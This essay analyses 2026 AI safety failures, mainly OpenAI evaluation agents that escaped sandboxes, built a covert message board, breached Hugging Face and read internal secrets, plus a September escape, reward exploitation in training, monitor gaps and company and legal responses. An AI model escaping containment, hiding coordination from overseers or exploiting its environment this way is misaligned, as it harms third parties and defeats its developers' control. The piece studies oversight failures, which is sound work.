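In 2022 the US-based Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate prediction) how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave this a chance of about 9% and the superforecasters about 2%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

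In another of the institute's studies, specialists in biology and biosecurity put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at about 0.3%. They thought it would rise to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of them did not expect that before 2030, but a model released in April 2025 already matched such a team on a test of such problems.

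A government that relied on the typical expert's forecast would therefore have prepared too slowly. The forecasts are weaker evidence about the companies, because their leaders generally expected faster progress than the experts did. A model's good score on a virology test also doesn't prove that it could guide a novice through the laboratory work.

OpenAI mistakenly believed it could contain the models it was testing. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July. To find out what the models could do, it evaluated their hacking ability without the safeguards it used in its products for customers. It also had monitors, AI models that read another model's written reasoning for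 signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these evaluations, so the sandbox was almost the only protection left.

OpenAI's premise that sandboxes alone could contain highly capable models was reasonable, but too much of the plan depended on it, as with the Israeli "concept" of 1973. OpenAI abandoned the premise quickly. By November, it had accepted in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain such models.

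### Who knew what about the Hugging Face break-in

The sandbox failure in July led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Most dates in the table come from OpenAI's account. The June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Hugging Face's announcement comes from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The date when Hugging Face shut the agents out comes from the blogger Dubach.

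| Date, 2026 | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents on the internet without permission | The observation did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents | On-call staff decided that the evaluation need not stop |
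| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents put an internal software service out of action | Security staff opened an incident, closed one route and later rebuilt the service |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and rebuilt their message board, but OpenAI's leaders did not know | OpenAI resumed its evaluations on the rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | It cut off access on 13 July |
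| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose | It announced the attack, which it had reported to the police |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate | It began to stop the evaluations |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | It told Hugging Face, then the public |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face intrusion to discover that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack.

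OpenAI missed its earlier chances to stop it for different reasons. Like the FBI's Phoenix memo, the sighting in late May did not reach the people who could have used it. The alert of 27 June reached staff who could have stopped the evaluation, and they decided not to. Axios reports that responders traced the activity to the message board, but does not make clear whether they did so that day. On 5 July the security team treated the outage mainly as a software fault. The outage was what Barry Turner called a decoy, a problem that distracts people from a more serious one. The team's repair happened to wipe the message board, but nobody in charge asked why agents that were supposed to work alone had been leaving one another messages.

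The June decision is the best evidence of complacency, because staff had a specific warning and the power to act on it. How bad it looks depends on how many similar alerts they had handled and how many had proved harmless. But pausing an evaluation uses little more than time and computing power, so a pause could have been worthwhile even if most such alerts were false.

There is less evidence that the leaders were complacent. By the test applied to the Admiralty, a lost report counts against leaders only if they knew that such reports were getting lost. OpenAI's account doesn't establish that they knew, and the company said in August that it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs. In its technical report, as quoted by Axios, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a summary published the same day, it went slightly further and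 wrote that they should have.

OpenAI then changed its rules on who must respond and how fast. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas the engineers felt the night before Challenger's launch that they had to prove the danger.

The company also replayed the recorded July activity to see whether its improved monitors would have caught it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. The test probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had refined them using what it learned from the same incident.

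In a second breach, on 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet and contact an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had become much faster at detecting escapes but had again failed to prevent one.

Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta also said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's cases went back to April, and it disclosed them at the end of July. If OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records, one company's near miss helped another find its own. Babcock & Wilcox, by contrast, did not pass on the lessons of Davis-Besse to other plants before the accident at Three Mile Island.

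### Testing the revisions of safety rules

Barkett and colleagues propose, but do not carry out, a test for telling drift from learning in a company's safety framework, its published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. A company that is learning would revise its rules after new safety findings and keep or strengthen its thresholds. One that is drifting would revise them after competitive events, and over time the rules' language would become more permissive and the clauses that let the company adjust to its rivals more entrenched.

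Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* that December. The table lists important changes since the start of 2025, including some rules OpenAI announced separately from its framework.

| Date | Company | Change | Direction | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a further threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons | Stricter | Unclear |
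| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking manipulation, and allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a comparable model | Mostly looser | Competition |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Left some threats from insiders out of a security standard | Looser | Launch of Claude Opus 4 eight days later |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate | Looser | Competition |
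| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI | Listed manipulation as a risk again, in a separate document | Stricter | Laws in California and the EU |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | Announced a rewrite of its framework and wider monitoring | Stricter | Hugging Face break-in and tests of a new model, Astra |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI | Called for structured safety documents before a major training run continues | Stricter | The 2026 breaches |
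| October 2026 | OpenAI | Cut its most advanced models off from the internet during training | Stricter | The September breach |

The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the most disputed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented it as a sharper focus on the worst risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. Fortune (2025) emphasised that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model it rated a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI set conditions for this, including that it publicly admit the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

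Fortune also contrasted OpenAI's new willingness to release "high risk" models with its earlier limit of "medium". That change was partly in labeling, because the 2023 version rated a model with its safeguards in place, so a dangerous model with good safeguards could have qualified as medium.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions. In the review's assessment, though, the framework committed OpenAI to little, because it did not specify how certain the company had to be that its safeguards worked. By covering misaligned models, OpenAI's own rules had named a danger close to the one that materialised in the Hugging Face break-in more than a year later.

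OpenAI dropped manipulation on the grounds that it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unpersuasive, pointing out that the first version had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Manipulation returned in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company's practices meet California's law and the EU's code of practice. It lists manipulation beside hacking, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI had not announced any new discovery about manipulation, so legal requirements better explain its return, and Barkett's test has no category for them.

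Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision fits the prediction of drift best. Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, so its rule on pausing now depended on what they did. The company also promised regular reports on risk and a published plan for improving safety. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the field to less careful ones, but this argument does not rest on any finding that the models had become safer.

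Two rows cannot help to decide between drift and learning, because one has no clear trigger and the other followed a law. In the remaining six, all three looser changes have a competitive or commercial trigger, and all three stricter ones followed safety findings. If direction had nothing to do with trigger, a match that perfect would occur by chance once in

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 cases.

That is too generous, because OpenAI's three stricter rules were all part of one response to a single run of breaches. Counting them as one change leaves four cases and raises the chance of a perfect match to 1 in 4. The people who judged what triggered each change also already knew which way the rule had moved. For example, OpenAI's clause about rivals doesn't show that a particular rival's release prompted it.

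The pattern looks like drift until early 2026 and learning after July, but the sample is too small to establish either. A harder test would be whether the stricter rules last when a competitor next takes the lead.

The looser rules mattered in practice. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could not even continue to develop a model that still posed a critical risk after safeguards. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers, with its most dangerous abilities restricted. The 2023 rules might have allowed this release too, but only if OpenAI had argued that its safeguards reduced the risk to medium.

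Revisions to a policy are also only indirect evidence of normalisation in Vaughan's sense. OpenAI's training records are slightly more direct evidence. During one run, agents increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their environment when their proper tools did not work, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. But OpenAI's investigators found the increase only when they looked back after July. Nobody had examined the fault and judged it acceptable, as managers did with the O-rings, so Turner's incubation period describes this case better.

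### Who judges the models

OpenAI still decides for itself whether a model may move from training to internal use, and from there to release. In November, it described a safety review at each stage, with decisions that "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The wording leaves it unclear when review with the advisory group is required.

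Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July, the month of the break-in, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Outsiders cannot tell from these two statements which is right, so neither should carry much weight.

OpenAI let outsiders study the July incident. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could remove material from the report, but METR states that, except where noted in it, nothing removed was important to the report's conclusions.

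These investigators looked at how the agents had behaved, so the account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, rests largely on the company's own word. A historian of complacency would most want to check that account. Outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, did help validate the company's findings.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would need to let investigators run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests retraining models without certain data to find out what caused the behaviour. It accepts that a quicker, narrower inquiry is useful for establishing basic facts. In American aviation, accident investigators do not need the manufacturer's permission to open an inquiry.

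OpenAI published the warnings it had missed and admitted that its agents had also read 956 secrets stored in its own systems, which counts against the suspicion that it was hiding its failures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found matters that OpenAI had not disclosed. Attorneys general may learn more because they can demand documents. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and others asked the company to preserve its records.

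On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would face no penalty under it. By contrast, Congress wrote disclosure rules for aircraft manufacturers into law after the 737 MAX crashes.

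OpenAI proposed common standards later in the year. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a set level of capability. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its scores, but they come from its internal code and nobody outside the company can verify them. The Navy's torpedo station similarly relied on its own depth recorder, and that dispute was settled by firing torpedoes through a net, where anyone could measure the depth of the hole.

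### Pauses and held releases

By August, OpenAI's leaders clearly believed the warning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern: the break-in and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company announced on 7 August that it was pausing internal work on Astra until the work met stricter security controls.

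For two weeks, the company also stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold, and that the company described the changes as part of a wider tightening of standards, not solely a response to the break-in. The new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

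The breach of 20 September led to the second pause in three months, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions cost money and caused delays in a competitive market, so they are good evidence against complacency. The night before Challenger's last flight, NASA's managers argued against a much shorter delay. However, OpenAI's pauses were short, and the company decided for itself when to start and end them.

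The evidence of complacency is stronger on internet access. After July, OpenAI removed some of the connections through which a model in training might reach the internet, but kept others for tasks such as logging and checking identities. It then had its own AI agents attack the remaining services. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. OpenAI cut off access completely only after the September breach.

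OpenAI had reasons to hesitate before cutting off model training from the internet. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer as saying in September that training needs many outside tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers keep changing the training environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that isolating data centres from the internet would in practice mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the added safety would justify this for a company acting alone.

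By October, however, OpenAI had built a large stored collection of web pages for its models to use instead, and Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. A remedy was therefore possible by then, though perhaps not in July. The company's delay seems to reflect a risk it accepted for a reason but underestimated, more than indifference.

OpenAI's later measures meet several of the conditions that helped British air defence. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system that can stop any research task within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, it blocks requests to the models until it works again. Continual attacks by OpenAI's own agents serve as rehearsals. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes preparing structured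 safety documents before any further frontier training run. It calls full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star", so OpenAI had not yet set a standard that could block a run.

Competition remains the main obstacle to acting alone. According to InfoCom, OpenAI complained that it had paused at some cost without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put forward ideas for legislation on the pace of development. OpenAI's proposal did not specify how anyone would enforce its limits or what role governments might play.

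### Laws and their starting dates

Some governments had acted before the break-in. The EU's AI Act imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, three weeks after the agents entered Hugging Face. Since then it has been able to demand documents, test models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market. The research model most responsible for the break-in was for OpenAI's internal use, so it is unclear how far the Act would have covered it even if the Commission had already had these powers.

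California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These incidents are mostly events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, but they also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the July break-in qualified. A reporting law that doesn't clearly cover near misses will miss many events that offer lessons with little harm done.

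These laws are evidence against the claim that governments were generally complacent. OpenAI also returned manipulation to its list of risks, which suggests that the laws had some effect even before the EU could impose fines. But legislators wrote them with released products and serious harm in mind, and the clearest warning of 2026 came from an unreleased model that harmed nobody.

### The evidence by mechanism

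| Mechanism | What would show it | Evidence for complacency | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that rule out a threat | Plans that fail if one assumption is wrong | OpenAI tested hacking ability with its monitors off and trusted the sandbox. Experts underestimated AI progress | OpenAI gave up relying on sandboxes alone within months, and had named misalignment inside the company as a risk in 2025 |
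| Warnings lost or dismissed | A dated warning that the people in charge never received or wrongly set aside | The sighting in late May went no further, and staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June | Monitors flagged the September breach within 15 minutes |
| Drift | Rules that loosen after competitors' moves, or faults that people accept because nothing bad has followed | OpenAI loosened its rules in April 2025, and Anthropic in May 2025 and February 2026 | OpenAI tightened its rules after the 2026 breaches, and nobody is known to have accepted the agents' misconduct as normal |
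| Dependent judges | The maker controls the tests, the evidence or the terms of an inquiry | METR's team had six days on OpenAI's terms, and the White House accord has no legal force | OpenAI published damaging facts about itself, and state attorneys general began to demand records |
| Failure to act on an accepted threat | Leaders who acknowledge the danger but delay a remedy within reach | OpenAI cut off internet access in training only after a second breach, and the EU's powers began after the break-in | OpenAI paused training twice and held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
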